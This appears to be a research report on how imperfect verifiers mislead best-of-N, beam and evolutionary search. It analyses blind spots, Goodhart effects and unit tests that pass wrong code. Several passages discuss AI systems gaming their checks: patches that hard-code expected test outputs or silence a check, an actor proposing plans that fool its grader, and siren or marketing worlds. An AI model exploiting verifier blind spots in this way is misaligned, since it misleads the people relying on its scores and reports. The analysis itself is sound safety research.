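Many verifiers give scores, and the search submits the candidate with the highest score. Suppose each candidate has a true value V and a score V + X, where the error X is independent of V and both follow the standard normal distribution. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2. The highest of 1,000 standard normal draws is 3.24 on average, so the best score among 1,000 candidates is about 3.24 × √2 = 4.6. On average, half of any score is error, because value and error contribute equally to the spread of the scores, so the winner's true value averages about 2.3.

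Smith and Winkler (2006) named this disappointment the optimizer's curse. It occurs even though the verifier's errors average zero, because a candidate whose error raises its score is more likely to win. The curse is fairly mild, since a candidate worth 2.3 is still better than about 99% of the others. Further draws also continue to help, and the best of 10,000 scores 5.4 and is worth 2.7. Random error mainly lengthens the search. This noisy verifier needs roughly 250,000 draws to find a candidate worth 3.24, which a perfect verifier would find among 1,000.

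Scoring the winner a second time reveals the overestimate under fresh noise, because the new score averages 2.3, but not under frozen noise, because the score is 4.6 again. Halving every score would correct the estimate in both cases, but it would not change which candidate wins.

### A rare class with very high scores

Now suppose one candidate in 1,000 falls in a blind spot, where the verifier always gives a score of 10 although the true value is −2. In practice, no ordinary candidate scores that high, so the search picks a blind-spot candidate whenever its sample contains one.

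| Candidates drawn | Chance that the sample contains the class | Winner's average value without the class | Winner's average value with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.09 | 1.06 |
| 100 | 10% | 1.77 | 1.41 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 2.29 | −0.42 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 2.72 | −2.00 |

The search appears to work well up to 100 draws, but at 10,000 it almost always returns one of the worst candidates available. The usual measures of accuracy barely reflect the problem. The class raises the verifier's mean squared error only from 1 to 1.14, and a check of 100 random candidates would miss the class nine times out of ten.

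Both examples are cases of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Scott Garrabrant divides the law into four effects, including regressional and extremal Goodhart. In regressional Goodhart, choosing a high score also chooses a high error, as with the independent normal error above, but the highest score is still the best choice available and more selection still helps. In extremal Goodhart, selection reaches unusual candidates for which the ordinary relation between score and value no longer holds, as in the table, so a search can do better by selecting less.

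The table would look the same if the candidates scoring 10 had nothing in common. In a single round, no candidate inherits anything from the winner, so frozen noise does as much damage as a blind spot of equal frequency and size. Their effects differ once the search starts building new candidates from the winner.

Iyengar showed that when the top-scoring candidate is selected, the success rate approaches the share of correct candidates among those with the very highest scores as N grows. That share can be far above or below the average precision across all the candidates the verifier would accept. Iyengar found an example of each with Weaver, a method that combines many weak verifiers into one score. On the MATH-500 problems, picking the top Weaver score gave the right answer 86% to 93% of the time, against about 81% when language model judges selected the answer. On the harder science questions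 of GPQA, it was right about 43% of the time, less than the 46% to 49% from a single call to a judge.

### Heavy tails and unequal spreads

Selection can also fail if very large errors are common enough, even when the errors are independent of the candidate's value. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) analyse a search that accepts only candidates whose score V + X exceeds a bar t, and calculate the average value of those candidates as t rises. They assume that the error X is independent of the value V and that V has a finite mean.

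Suppose V has no upper limit and, as t grows, the chance that X exceeds t + 1 becomes negligible compared with the chance that it exceeds t, as happens with normal errors. Then the average value of the accepted candidates grows without bound. If instead X is subexponential, a slightly stronger condition than being heavy-tailed, and the tail of V is sufficiently lighter than that of X, the average value of the accepted candidates falls back to the average of all candidates, and a very demanding search does no better than a random draw.

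The most likely way to reach a high score depends on how the error is distributed. When value and error are both standard normal, a score of 20 is most likely about 10 of value plus 10 of error, because one draw of 20 is far less likely than two draws of 10. If the error instead exceeds 20 once in 400 draws, a score of 20 almost certainly belongs to an ordinary candidate with a huge error, because the value reaches 10 less than once in 10²³ draws.

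When error is heavy-tailed and independent of true value, selection gains nothing, but the winner is on average no worse than a random candidate. The blind spot in the table does worse because the candidates with the error also have low value. Kwa and colleagues concede that independence seems not to hold in practice, so their reassuring theorem about light-tailed error does not apply to blind spots.

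They also examined two reward models, which are verifiers trained on human preferences, to see which kind of tail they have. The larger one, Starling 7B-alpha, gave scores that were close to normally distributed to 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. Its scores for 30,000 random strings of tokens were harder to classify. An optimiser that searched directly for high-scoring token sequences got no higher than 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for ordinary output. This is decent evidence that these models' errors were light-tailed, but a sample of 16,000 texts would probably miss a class that occurs once in a million.

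A milder imbalance is enough to turn selection harmful if there are only right and wrong answers. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, let the scores of correct answers follow a normal distribution with mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and those of wrong answers one with μ_w and σ_w. Correct answers score higher on average, but wrong answers vary more. The highest of n normal draws lies near μ + σ√(2 ln n), so the spread matters more as n grows. Setting the two maxima equal gives the number of draws at which the best wrong answer catches up:

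n* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)).

Suppose μ_c exceeds μ_w by 1 and σ_c = 1. The wrong answers catch up at about 7 draws if σ_w = 1.5, and at about 3,000 if σ_w = 1.25. Yano and colleagues present n* as a rough scale rather than the exact best number of draws, and it doesn't account for the share of candidates that are correct. Accuracy improves from one draw to two whenever μ_c exceeds μ_w, but it eventually falls toward zero as draws increase whenever σ_w exceeds σ_c.

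### The ROC curve

For tasks with a right answer, the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve covers all of these cases. It plots the verifier's true acceptance rate T against its false acceptance rate F as the acceptance threshold falls from the highest score to the lowest. As the threshold falls, the verifier accepts more correct candidates and more wrong ones. In *ROC-n-reroll*, Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025) prove that on any given question, the accuracy of best-of-N depends only on N, the generator's accuracy p and this curve.

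For large N, only the highest scores matter, and they correspond to the start of the curve, where T and F are close to zero. If the curve starts at the origin with slope T′(0), accuracy approaches

T′(0)p / (T′(0)p + 1 − p).

The slope is the ratio of the verifier's acceptance rate for correct candidates to its acceptance rate for wrong ones when its threshold is very high. In the example with 20% correct candidates, acceptance rates of 90% and 10% give a slope of 9, and the formula returns the ceiling of 69%. Two fresh checks give a slope of 0.81/0.01 = 81 and a ceiling of 95%. If only candidates in a blind spot receive the highest scores, the slope and the limit are both 0.

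Dorner and colleagues also prove that more candidates never lower accuracy if the curve is concave, meaning that its slope never rises from left to right. A higher score is then always at least as good a sign of correctness as a lower one. The curve is concave when errors are normally distributed with the same spread on correct and wrong candidates. It is not concave with the unequal spreads that Yano and colleagues study, or with a blind spot at the top of the scores. For right-or-wrong tasks, whether extra sampling can lower accuracy therefore depends on whether some high scores are worse signs of correctness than lower ones.

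The same paper compares best-of-N with rejection sampling, which draws candidates one at a time and submits the first that meets a fixed threshold. When the curve is concave, rejection sampling is at least as accurate for the same average number of draws. This advantage disappears at large budgets because both methods approach the same accuracy.

Early results are weak evidence about that limit, because the gain from one candidate to two depends on the area under the whole curve, while the limit depends on its slope at one end. Dorner and colleagues prove that for any verifier whose limit is below 1, and any N, there are two other verifiers with almost the same accuracy up to N, one of which eventually reaches perfect accuracy and the other zero. If the curve has to be concave, accuracy can't collapse, but a verifier that eventually reaches perfect accuracy can still look like one that stalls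 at the start.

Dorner and colleagues observed this on grade-school mathematics problems from the GSM8K set, using language models to score each answer from 0 to 10. On one question, with Qwen3-1.7B as the generator, different verifiers performed almost identically up to three candidates and then diverged. Over the whole set, the verifiers Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B tied at small budgets and diverged at larger ones. The formulas also closely matched the measured accuracies on individual questions. This confirms the mathematics more than it shows that the formulas can forecast accuracy, because the researchers estimated each curve from the same 1,000 responses they used to simulate the search.

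### Resampling programs until they pass

Unit tests give a concrete example of the ceiling. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) used HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short Python tasks with limited tests, along with HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which add many more tests for the same tasks. The original tests served as the verifier and the extended tests as the standard of correctness. For each model and task, they used at least 200 programs on HumanEval+ and 50 on MBPP+.

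In one HumanEval task, the program must return the positive numbers in a list. A program written by the model CodeGen-6B also converts each number to an integer, so 2.5 becomes 2. The original tests contain only integers, so programs with this fault form a blind spot.

Resampling cannot reduce the share of passing programs that are wrong, because each new program comes from the same generator and faces the same tests. If a weak model's passing programs are correct less often than a strong model's first attempts, the weak model cannot match the strong one's accuracy however many samples it draws. Many of the models that Stroebl and colleagues tested could not match GPT-4o for this reason. Weaker models' passing programs were wrong more often. This pattern came largely from tasks with poor tests, and it was stronger among tasks where fewer than 90% of passing programs were correct. These made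 up 70 of 150 tasks on HumanEval+ and 128 of 321 on MBPP+.

A ceiling alone does not make extra attempts harmful, since S_N never falls as N grows. Stroebl and colleagues therefore added a penalty for submitting a wrong program. A correct submission scored 1, a wrong one lost 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8, and finding no passing program scored 0. They replayed the samples in 1,000 random orders, allowing up to 200 attempts. With a penalty of 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they plotted, even though making an attempt carried no penalty.

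The best limit is low because tasks differ in difficulty. Easy tasks usually produce a correct program within the first few attempts, so a search that is still going is probably stuck on a hard one. Stroebl and colleagues describe this with a small model fitted to Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval+. It assumes that 58% of tasks are easy, with an 87% chance of a correct program per attempt, and the rest are hard, with a 13% chance. The tests accept every correct program and 25% of wrong ones. Working through the first three attempts gives:

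| Attempt, if all earlier ones failed the tests | Chance that the task is easy | Correct program passes | Wrong program passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 58% | 55.9% | 11.0% |
| Second | 17% | 25.7% | 18.6% |
| Third | 3% | 15.2% | 21.2% |

If the penalty for a wrong submission equals the reward for a correct one, the third attempt loses more than it gains, so the search should stop after two. If the penalty is twice the reward, the search should stop after one. If the penalty is more than about five times the reward, even the first attempt is not worth making.

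The best limit on attempts was often much higher for the Code Llama and Command models, whose share of wrong submissions rose much more slowly with further attempts. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference. They also did not measure how much harm a wrong program does in any real deployment, so their result does not justify a general rule of stopping before ten attempts.

### Why stronger generators both help and fool the tests

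In the HumanEval samples that Stroebl and colleagues released, Iyengar found what looks like the opposite pattern. The tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those by GPT-4o. Across 17 models, the rank correlation between a model's accuracy and this false acceptance rate was 0.97. Iyengar presents the finding as a replication, but Stroebl and colleagues plot a different quantity, the share of passing programs that are wrong.

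A smaller share of the strong model's passing programs can be wrong even if its wrong programs pass the tests more often. Suppose the weak model writes correct programs 10% of the time, the strong model does so 85% of the time, and the tests accept every correct program. Of 1,000 programs by the weak model, 100 are correct and all pass, and about 14 of the 900 wrong ones also pass, so 12% of the passing programs are wrong. Of 1,000 by the strong model, 850 are correct and all pass, and about 47 of the 150 wrong ones also pass, so 5% of the passing programs are wrong. The strong model's wrong programs pass twenty times as often, but it writes far fewer of them for each correct program.

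The pass rate is probably higher because a strong model seldom makes the crude mistakes that any test would catch. Its remaining wrong programs tend to contain errors that the tests cannot detect. A false acceptance rate measured on one model's output can therefore be much too low for a better model.

For verifiers that give scores, much of this effect may depend on where the acceptance threshold is set. Iyengar used 19 reward models to score MATH-500 answers from Llama-3.1 8B and 70B. At a fixed threshold, 16 of the 19 accepted the 70B model's wrong answers more often than the 8B model's. When Iyengar adjusted the threshold for each generator so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only 9 of the 19 did, which is what chance would produce. A unit test suite has no such threshold to adjust, so changing the generator means measuring the suite's false acceptance rate again.

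## Why does sequential search build on blind spots?

Blind spots and scattered frozen errors do equal damage in one round of selection, but blind spots do more once the generator builds new candidates from the winners. If a candidate won by luck, the verifier's errors on its descendants are drawn anew, so the advantage disappears. But when the verifier overrates a property that made a candidate win, most of the candidate's descendants share that property and are overrated too.

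### What descendants inherit

Animal breeders have a similar problem. A heavy hen may have genes for size, or she may have had the best place at the feeder, and only the genes reach her chicks. Quantitative genetics, which studies traits that vary by degree, describes the effect with the breeder's equation:

R = h² × S.

Suppose a flock averages 2.0 kg and the breeder selects parents that average 2.6 kg as a group. The selection differential, S, is the 0.6 kg difference between the two averages. If the chicks average 2.2 kg as adults, the response, R, is their 0.2 kg gain over the original flock. The heritability, h², is the fraction of the parents' difference that appears in the chicks, R/S, which is one third here.

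In a search, S is the average score of the candidates kept in a round minus the average score of all candidates in that round. R is the rise in the average score from one round's candidates to the next, before any new selection. Heritability is the share of S that remains after the generator alters the kept candidates and the verifier scores the results. Most random edits make a candidate worse, so a real search gains less than the equation predicts.

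A score can combine three things: the candidate's true value V, an error B that its descendants inherit, and an error X that each new candidate draws afresh. Frozen noise belongs in X, because an edited candidate gets a new draw, although the original keeps its lucky score while it stays in the pool. If the three are independent and edits leave V and B unchanged on average, the heritability of the score is

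h² = (Var(V) + Var(B)) / (Var(V) + Var(B) + Var(X)).

V and B enter this formula in the same way, so high heritability in a search can mean either that the verifier is accurate or that it makes the same mistake about parent and child. High heritability is a good sign for a breeder, who can weigh the birds directly.

The following illustration assumes normal distributions, a search that keeps the top 10% in each round, and a generator that restores the original spread each time. True value has a variance of 1 in every row, and so does the error in the first two. In the third row, the error has a variance of 4 and a correlation of −0.8 with true value, as when candidates score higher by giving up something the verifier doesn't measure.

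| Error in the score | Change in true value per round | True value of the winners after 10 rounds | Overestimate in their scores after 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawn afresh for each candidate | +1.24 | 12.4 | 1.2 |
| Inherited, unrelated to value | +1.24 | 12.4 | 12.4 |
| Inherited, at the expense of value | −0.78 | −7.8 | 31.4 |

When errors are drawn fresh each round, the overestimate doesn't accumulate, because errors from one round don't carry over to the next. Inherited error that is unrelated to true value builds up alongside it, which makes the scores misleading but does no other harm. In the third case, the score rises by 2.35 a round while the candidates get worse. The change in true value per round is S × Cov(V, score)/Var(score), which is negative when Cov(V, B) is below −Var(V). Selection therefore lowers true value only if inherited error rises, on average, by more than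 one point for each point that value falls.

### From one in a thousand to half the population

Averages hide a rare class, so this example counts descendants directly, again with illustrative numbers. Suppose a blind spot contains 1 in 1,000 candidates, and its members leave 1.5 times as many descendants per round as the others. This would happen if the verifier passed 90% of them and 60% of everything else, and every survivor left the same number of descendants. If all descendants of blind-spot candidates stay in the blind spot, the odds that a random candidate belongs to it grow by half each round. After t rounds the odds are 1.5^t to 999, so they become even after ln 999 / ln 1.5, or about 17, rounds.

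For comparison, suppose that the verifier gives 1 in 1,000 candidates the same advantage through random error, drawn separately for each candidate. These candidates also leave 1.5 times as many descendants, but each descendant still has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting the advantage itself.

| Rounds | Blind spot, all descendants stay | Blind spot, 20% of descendants leave | Lucky candidates under fresh noise (expected) |
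|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 0.8% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 5.5% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| 17 | 50% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 25 | 96% | 7.7% | 0.1% |
| 40 | over 99.9% | 31% | 0.1% |

The family of the first lucky candidates grows once, from 0.1% to 0.15% of the population, and then its expected share stays at 0.15%. In a small pool, one family can still take over by chance, but the probability depends on the family's size, not on the verifier's original mistake.

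The middle column shows how much the outcome depends on descendants staying in the blind spot. If a fraction ε of them leave each round, the group inside it at first grows by a factor of 1.5 × (1 − ε) per round relative to the rest. When 20% leave, the group still grows but levels off at 40% of the population. When a third or more leave, it never becomes established, even though the verifier misjudges every member.

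Growth in the blind spot's share of candidates is hard to notice early. At round 5, a random sample of 20 candidates would contain no member of the blind spot 86% of the time. This growth can happen even if the search isn't greedy. A mild preference of 90% to 60%, repeated for 25 rounds, multiplies the odds that a candidate is in the blind spot by about 25,000.

### Four conditions

The argument needs four conditions:

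1. The error persists when the verifier checks the same candidate again.
2. Descendants inherit the error.
3. The error raises the score above that of the honest candidates competing for the same places.
4. The search can reach a candidate that has the error.

Fresh noise fails the first condition, while frozen noise meets the first but fails the second. The other two conditions depend on more than the verifier, so the same blind spot can ruin one search and have no effect on another.

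The third condition depends on the other candidates in the pool. A patch that silences a check can at best pass every unit test, so it cannot outscore a correct patch, which also passes them all. But it can outscore genuine attempts that still fail some tests, so the danger comes before a correct patch enters the pool. If the verifier gives open-ended scores, the danger remains even after that, because a candidate that exploits a blind spot may score higher than any correct one.

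Whether a search reaches a blind spot depends on its resources and how closely it relies on the verifier. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) considers a main system supervised by a helper model. The main system is more likely to exploit the helper if it is trained on the helper's signal and has more computation available to develop an exploit. It is less likely to do so if its goal is largely unrelated to the helper's output. An inspection tool that never influences which candidates survive may share the verifier's blind spots, but the search does not tend to move toward them.

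### Slopes and isolated peaks

Rarity protects a search from a blind spot only if nothing leads the search toward it. Suppose each candidate is a string of 100 bits, and the blind spot requires 20 particular bits to be 1. If having only 19 of them set doesn't raise the score, the blind spot is an isolated peak. A random string has all 20 set with probability 1 in 2²⁰, so random sampling needs about a million draws on average to find one.

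Now let each of the 20 bits raise the score a little. The (1+1) evolutionary algorithm, which here flips each bit with probability 1/100, can collect them one at a time. The chance that it flips one particular bit and no other is 0.01 × 0.99⁹⁹, or about 0.0037. With i bits still missing, the next improvement therefore takes at most about 270/i rounds on average. Adding these waits for i from 20 down to 1 gives

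270 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/20) ≈ 970 rounds.

If the blind spot requires 40 bits, finding the isolated version takes about a trillion draws, while finding the sloping one takes fewer than 1,200 rounds. For the sloping version, estimating the risk from how often random candidates fall in the blind spot would be wrong by a factor of nearly a billion.

In program repair, suppose a patch's score is the number of tests it passes. A patch that hard-codes the expected output for one test gains a point, and a descendant that does the same for a second test gains another. A genuine fix may require several changes before any failing test passes. In that case, the score rewards each step toward exploiting the blind spot but gives no credit for partial progress toward the fix. A single pass-or-fail verdict would remove these incremental rewards, but it would also remove the guidance that makes sequential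 search worthwhile on other problems.

### Beam search, refinement and agents

Step-level beam search might keep 8 of 64 partial solutions at each step and write 8 continuations of each. A blind spot can then spread one mistake to every partial solution in two steps. Suppose one partial solution assumes that a variable is positive, although the problem doesn't say so, and the verifier consistently ranks solutions with this assumption highest. The search keeps that solution and writes 8 continuations, which all contain the assumption. At the next step, these take all 8 surviving places, so the next 64 partial solutions all share the mistake.

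A partial solution that ranked first by luck also gets 8 continuations. If the verifier rereads the whole solution and makes new random errors each time, these continuations have no special advantage, so on average at most one of them is among the next 8 survivors. But if the verifier checks only the newest step, a mistake that passed by luck stays in the solution because no later check examines it.

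Iterative refinement often has only one candidate, so blind spots build up through repair rather than through competition among candidates. The generator repairs the faults the verifier reports and leaves the rest. Suppose a draft has ten faults, eight of which the verifier can detect. Each round, the generator repairs half of the detectable faults. It also introduces one new fault every two rounds on average, and one in five new faults is undetectable. The total falls to about 3.5 faults by round 6, then rises to 4.8 by round 20. The detectable faults level off at 0.8, so the verifier's reports don't show that the draft is getting worse. If the verifier instead misses a fault at random half the time, and the generator repairs it once reported, the fault has a 1 in 32 chance of lasting five rounds.

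*Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) analyses the same process when the loop retrains the generator. A cheap language model answers questions, a stronger one checks the answers, and the cheap model trains on corrections of the rejected answers. If the cheap model is wrong on a share q₀ of questions and the verifier accepts a share β₀ of those wrong answers, then a share q₀β₀ of all questions get wrong answers that produce no corrections to train on. Rajput and colleagues conjecture that the share of wrong answers reaching users settles near q₀β₀, or below it if training on the detected errors also repairs some undetected ones.

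Rajput and colleagues tested this in a simulation with a simple classifier and a q₀β₀ of 0.334. Over eight rounds, the error rate fell from 0.33 to 0.25 and settled there, while the verifier's own estimate stayed near 0.05. When the loop also trained the model on accepted answers, including false acceptances, the error settled higher, at 0.30. They acknowledge that a positive floor follows almost automatically from how they built the simulation. It is more informative that both loops ended below q₀β₀, which means blind-spot errors were not perfectly heritable. When they ran the loop with real language models, training made the cheap model worse, so only the theory and the simulation support the predicted floor.

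A multi-step agent can carry an error in full into later steps because it treats each accepted output as a premise for the next step. Suppose an agent moving a database concludes that a column stores times in UTC when it stores local time, and the verifier accepts this. The agent then writes code that correctly converts times from UTC. The verifier accepts this code and each later step because they would be right if the premise were true. The error can therefore persist without any advantage over correct alternatives, as long as it passes the checks that could expose it.

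If an agent gets a step wrong 10% of the time and retries rejected steps, and the verifier accepts every correct step and 10% of wrong ones, then 1.1% of accepted steps are wrong. Over 20 steps, the chance that at least one accepted step is wrong is 20%. Checking each accepted step again before the agent relies on it reduces this chance to 2.2% if the verifier's errors are random and independent between checks. If the wrong steps that pass are all in a blind spot, the second check accepts them too, and the chance stays at 20%.

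### Siren worlds

Some writers on AI safety have concluded that powerful search against any imperfect verifier is dangerous. Armstrong (2014), in *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search*, imagines people searching through possible futures, inspecting each one and approving or rejecting it. He first supposes that a malicious AI designs the candidates. People's inspection criteria are much simpler than a whole future, so the AI can satisfy them while hiding enormous suffering. Armstrong calls such a future a siren world.

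He then removes the AI. If a siren world is possible, it is already among the candidates, and a thorough enough search will find it. The search will also favour what he calls marketing worlds, which conceal no deliberate evil but are optimised entirely for making a good impression. Genuinely good worlds are unlikely to come first, because some of the effort that goes into making them good could have gone into making them look good. Adding an automated filter before the human inspection doesn't solve the problem, because the search then favours worlds that pass the filter and impress the inspectors.

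A reader suggested calling this overfitting, a plainer name. Armstrong replied that overfitting strictly means fitting random error, whereas his search fits the wrong target, approval instead of goodness. In this report's terms, the inspectors have a blind spot and would approve the same world again.

Armstrong recommends limiting the search. People could choose at random among acceptable worlds instead of taking the best, or consider only the roughly 33 million worlds that follow from 25 yes-or-no decisions. In the comments, he describes a case where 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ worlds is acceptable and 1 in 10¹²⁰ is a siren or marketing world. A search of between 10¹⁰⁰ and 10¹²⁰ worlds would probably find an acceptable world and no dangerous one.

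This remedy works for independent draws. In a sequential search, following a slope can lead to a class of candidates that random sampling would almost never find, and choosing at random among acceptable candidates in every round can still let a blind spot dominate, as in the 90% and 60% example. However, when a reader asked how anyone could search whole futures, Armstrong answered partly that an AI might ask people to approve a simulation of its plan, which is closer to the original siren world, which has a designer, than to blind search.

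The strongest objection in the comments is that the world that scores highest with the inspectors, even if it isn't the best, isn't necessarily worse than a random acceptable one. If the inspectors' judgment is the best available evidence, the top-scoring world is still the best bet. Armstrong answered that a world with the most bananas probably has no apples, because effort and energy that could have produced apples go into bananas instead. Under the breeder's equation, the objector is right when inherited error is unrelated to value, and more selection still improves the candidates. Armstrong's conclusion requires a steep enough tradeoff between appearance and value. He argues that the tradeoff would be that steep but doesn't measure it.

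### Goodhart's curse

Eliezer Yudkowsky named a more general version of the argument Goodhart's curse. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse* defines it for an agent that optimises a measure U in the hope of obtaining true value V. The agent tends to end up where U exceeds V, even without looking for errors, because U is unusually likely to be very high there. A stronger agent searches more possibilities and finds smaller flaws. Following the slope of a mistaken estimate also amplifies its upward errors, so the agent need not list the candidates one by one.

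In this form the curse includes the optimizer's curse, which random errors alone can cause. But the article then separates two gaps that closely match the distinction between random errors and blind spots. Let T be the formal target that the designers gave the agent and U the agent's current estimate of T. As the agent learns more, U approaches T and estimation errors tend to disappear. Learning more about T does not close the gap between T and V, because that gap comes from the designers' mistake in defining the target.

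The article uses this to question whether uncertainty about values would keep an AI safe. In its example, the designers define human values in terms of human brains, but under their definition the best outcome is giving people heroin. While the AI knows little about brains, it is uncertain and listens when people object. Once it has scanned a brain in detail, it is certain which values the definition specifies, and objections no longer count as evidence. The uncertainty protected people only because it happened to cover the part of the definition that was wrong.

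Arbital also concedes that nobody had yet convincingly stated the exact conditions for the curse. In Scott Garrabrant's counterexample, the measure has normally distributed error and the highest score remains the best choice, as in best-of-N sampling. Kwa and colleagues' results on heavy-tailed errors settle part of the question when error is independent of value. A comment on the article suggests that the counterexample seems so harmless because each candidate has only two numbers, whereas an image or a plan has thousands of details that a search can adjust to trigger the measure without producing what it is meant to detect. The same flexibility allows adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered, usually by following a gradient, until a classifier misjudges them.

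Goodhart's curse is therefore more useful as a warning to look for blind spots than as a prediction that every search will end in one. The four conditions are a better guide to when to expect that outcome, but they are not strictly necessary. For example, an agent that follows a single line of steps can carry a blind spot forward without meeting the third condition.

### Turner's argument against graders

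Alex Turner argues in *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs* (2022) that the mistake is in the agent's design. He considers an agent with an actor, which proposes plans, and a grader, which predicts how many diamonds each plan would produce. If the actor aims only for a high grade, it has no reason to prefer plans that produce diamonds over plans that fool the grader. Turner compares this actor to a child who cares only whether his mother would think he is working hard. The child behaves like one who cares about working hard until he is clever enough to find the flaws in her judgment.

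Turner objects to a finished agent that aims for high grades, but not to using a grader in training. An evolutionary search reaches a blind spot by selecting among undirected variations, whereas an actor that understands the grader can propose a blind-spot candidate on its first attempt, so his argument goes beyond inheritance. He doubts that anyone can build a grader that withstands such an actor, and proposes agents that value diamonds directly and consider only a few plans. Such an agent would try to avoid thoughts that might mislead it, while an actor seeking high grades would look for them.

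Wei Dai, another writer on the site, questioned whether this avoids the problem. He argued that an agent that picks the best of the plans it considers could still choose one that exploits its own judgment, just as people fall for cults and scams without searching every possible plan. Turner agreed and raised his estimate of how common dangerous ideas are, but maintained that the risk is much smaller for an agent that wants to avoid its own errors. Dai replied that a highly capable AI might need to search as much as a whole society does, and societies often come upon dangerous ideas. He added that charitable funders receive many proposals designed to impress them and respond by improving their evaluations rather than abandoning them. Turner thought the comparison weak because funders must deal with whoever applies, while a designer can choose not to build an adversary.

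Another commenter rejected the premise that planning amplifies small flaws in a goal. The commenter argued that predictions about the distant future are so uncertain that always taking the highest estimate mostly selects noise, and that a sensible planner would choose among options with probabilities that rise smoothly with their scores. Dai answered that this changes little when one option's estimated value is far above the rest. Under a common rule of this kind, the odds between two options are e raised to the difference in their scores, so a lead of 0.5 gives odds of 1.6 to 1 and a lead of 10 gives 22,000 to 1. Softer selection therefore protects against small random errors, but hardly at all against a blind spot that greatly inflates an option's score.

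One long reply accepts Turner's warning about graders but argues that his alternative moves the difficulty to training. Whoever trains an agent to value diamonds may accidentally reward it for pictures of diamonds, and the agent will then pursue pictures with all its ability. The grader also doesn't have to be perfect, only good enough that the agent can't exploit its errors. Considering only two or three plans isn't protection by itself, because the plans aren't random and their safety depends on what produced them. In the growth example, three candidates drawn at the start include at least one from the blind spot 0.3% of the time. After 25 rounds, all three come from the blind spot 89% of the time.

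## Can random errors also lead a search astray?

A verifier with purely random errors can mislead a search in at least four situations, although the central claim implies that it can only slow the search down. In each situation, one of the assumptions behind that claim fails.

### Steps that the search cannot undo

Suppose a problem takes 20 steps, only one path leads to a correct solution, and the verifier has a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting that path at each step. If the search permanently discards rejected paths, the correct path has a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of surviving all 20 steps. If the search instead follows the majority of three independent checks, the chance of a wrongful rejection falls to 0.7% per step, and the path survives 86% of the time.

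| Steps | One check per step | Majority of three | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 36% | 86% | 98% |
| 50 | 8% | 70% | 94% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 48% | 89% |

If a check rejects a correct path by chance, later checks cannot correct the mistake because the path has already left the search. A search that cannot backtrack therefore has reason to be lenient. If it discards a path only when two independent checks both reject it, the correct path survives 20 steps 95% of the time. But a wrong path that would pass one check in ten now passes 19% of the time, and each one that passes takes up room that a better path could use.

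If the verifier always repeats its verdict, extra checks leave the survival rate at 36%, but extra routes can raise it. With five correct routes whose errors are unrelated, at least one survives 89% of the time. If the errors on all five have the same cause, such as an unfamiliar notation, the figure is still 36%.

Random pruning can make a search fail, but it doesn't pull the search toward any particular class of wrong answers. (The next section turns to experiments on pruning in beam search.)

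The damage from a false rejection also depends on whether the generator can propose the same thing again. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (Botta, Li and colleagues, 2025) analyses a method that builds a text one token (a short piece of text) at a time. If the verifier rejects a token, the method draws another for the same place. In the paper's simplest example, the generator writes random strings of D zeros and ones, and only the string of all zeros is acceptable. Drawing complete strings until one passes takes an average of D × 2^D tokens, or about 21 million for D = 20. Checking each token as it is drawn reduces the average to 2D, or 40.

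That calculation assumes a perfect verifier. Suppose the verifier instead rejects a correct token 5% of the time, with fresh noise on each check. The generator will soon propose the same token again, so the expected number of tokens proposed rises only from 40 to about 42. If the noise is frozen, a wrongly rejected token is rejected every time, and the search fails 64% of the time, the same rate as with permanent pruning.

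Botta and colleagues also tested a version that backtracks. When the verifier rejects the text so far, the search erases the last few tokens and rewrites them with the generator's most likely choices. It can do this only a fixed number of times. With a trained and therefore imperfect verifier, this method produced valid test cases for Python functions more accurately and with less computation than the simpler methods they compared it with.

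### A fixed test set that the search can climb

In a typical machine learning competition, each submission is a list of predicted labels for a test set, and the organiser keeps the true labels secret. Kaggle, a company that hosts such competitions, scores every submission on one part of the test set, shows the result on a public leaderboard, and uses the rest for the final ranking. The public score contains a random error because the public part is a random sample. The error is also fixed, because the same submission always gets the same score.

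Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack that requires no knowledge of the subject. Suppose every label is 0 or 1 and 4,000 labels count toward the public score. The attacker then takes three steps:

1. Submit k lists of random labels.
2. Keep the lists that score at least 50%.
3. For each label, take the majority vote of the kept lists, and submit the result.

A random list gets 50% of the labels right on average, with a standard deviation of 0.79 percentage points. The lists that the attacker keeps average 50.63%, so each of them is right about a given label slightly more often than a coin. One such list is nearly useless, but out of 1,000 random lists the attacker keeps about 500, and a majority of 500 slightly informed votes is right about 61% of the time. As long as k is much smaller than the number n of public labels, the final score is roughly

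½ + 0.23 × √(k/n).

Blum and Hardt prove that the gain is at least of order √(k/n), with probability two thirds. Simply choosing the best of the random lists gains much less:

| Random submissions | Best single submission | Majority vote of those kept | Accuracy on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 52.0% | 53.6% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 52.6% | 61.1% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 53.0% | 81.4% | 50% |

The attack works because the frozen errors of different candidates are correlated. Each score is an average over 4,000 labels, so two lists that agree on most labels share most of their error. If the labels are random, the scores of two lists that agree on 90% of them have a correlation of 0.8. A candidate built from lists that scored too high by chance therefore tends to score too high as well.

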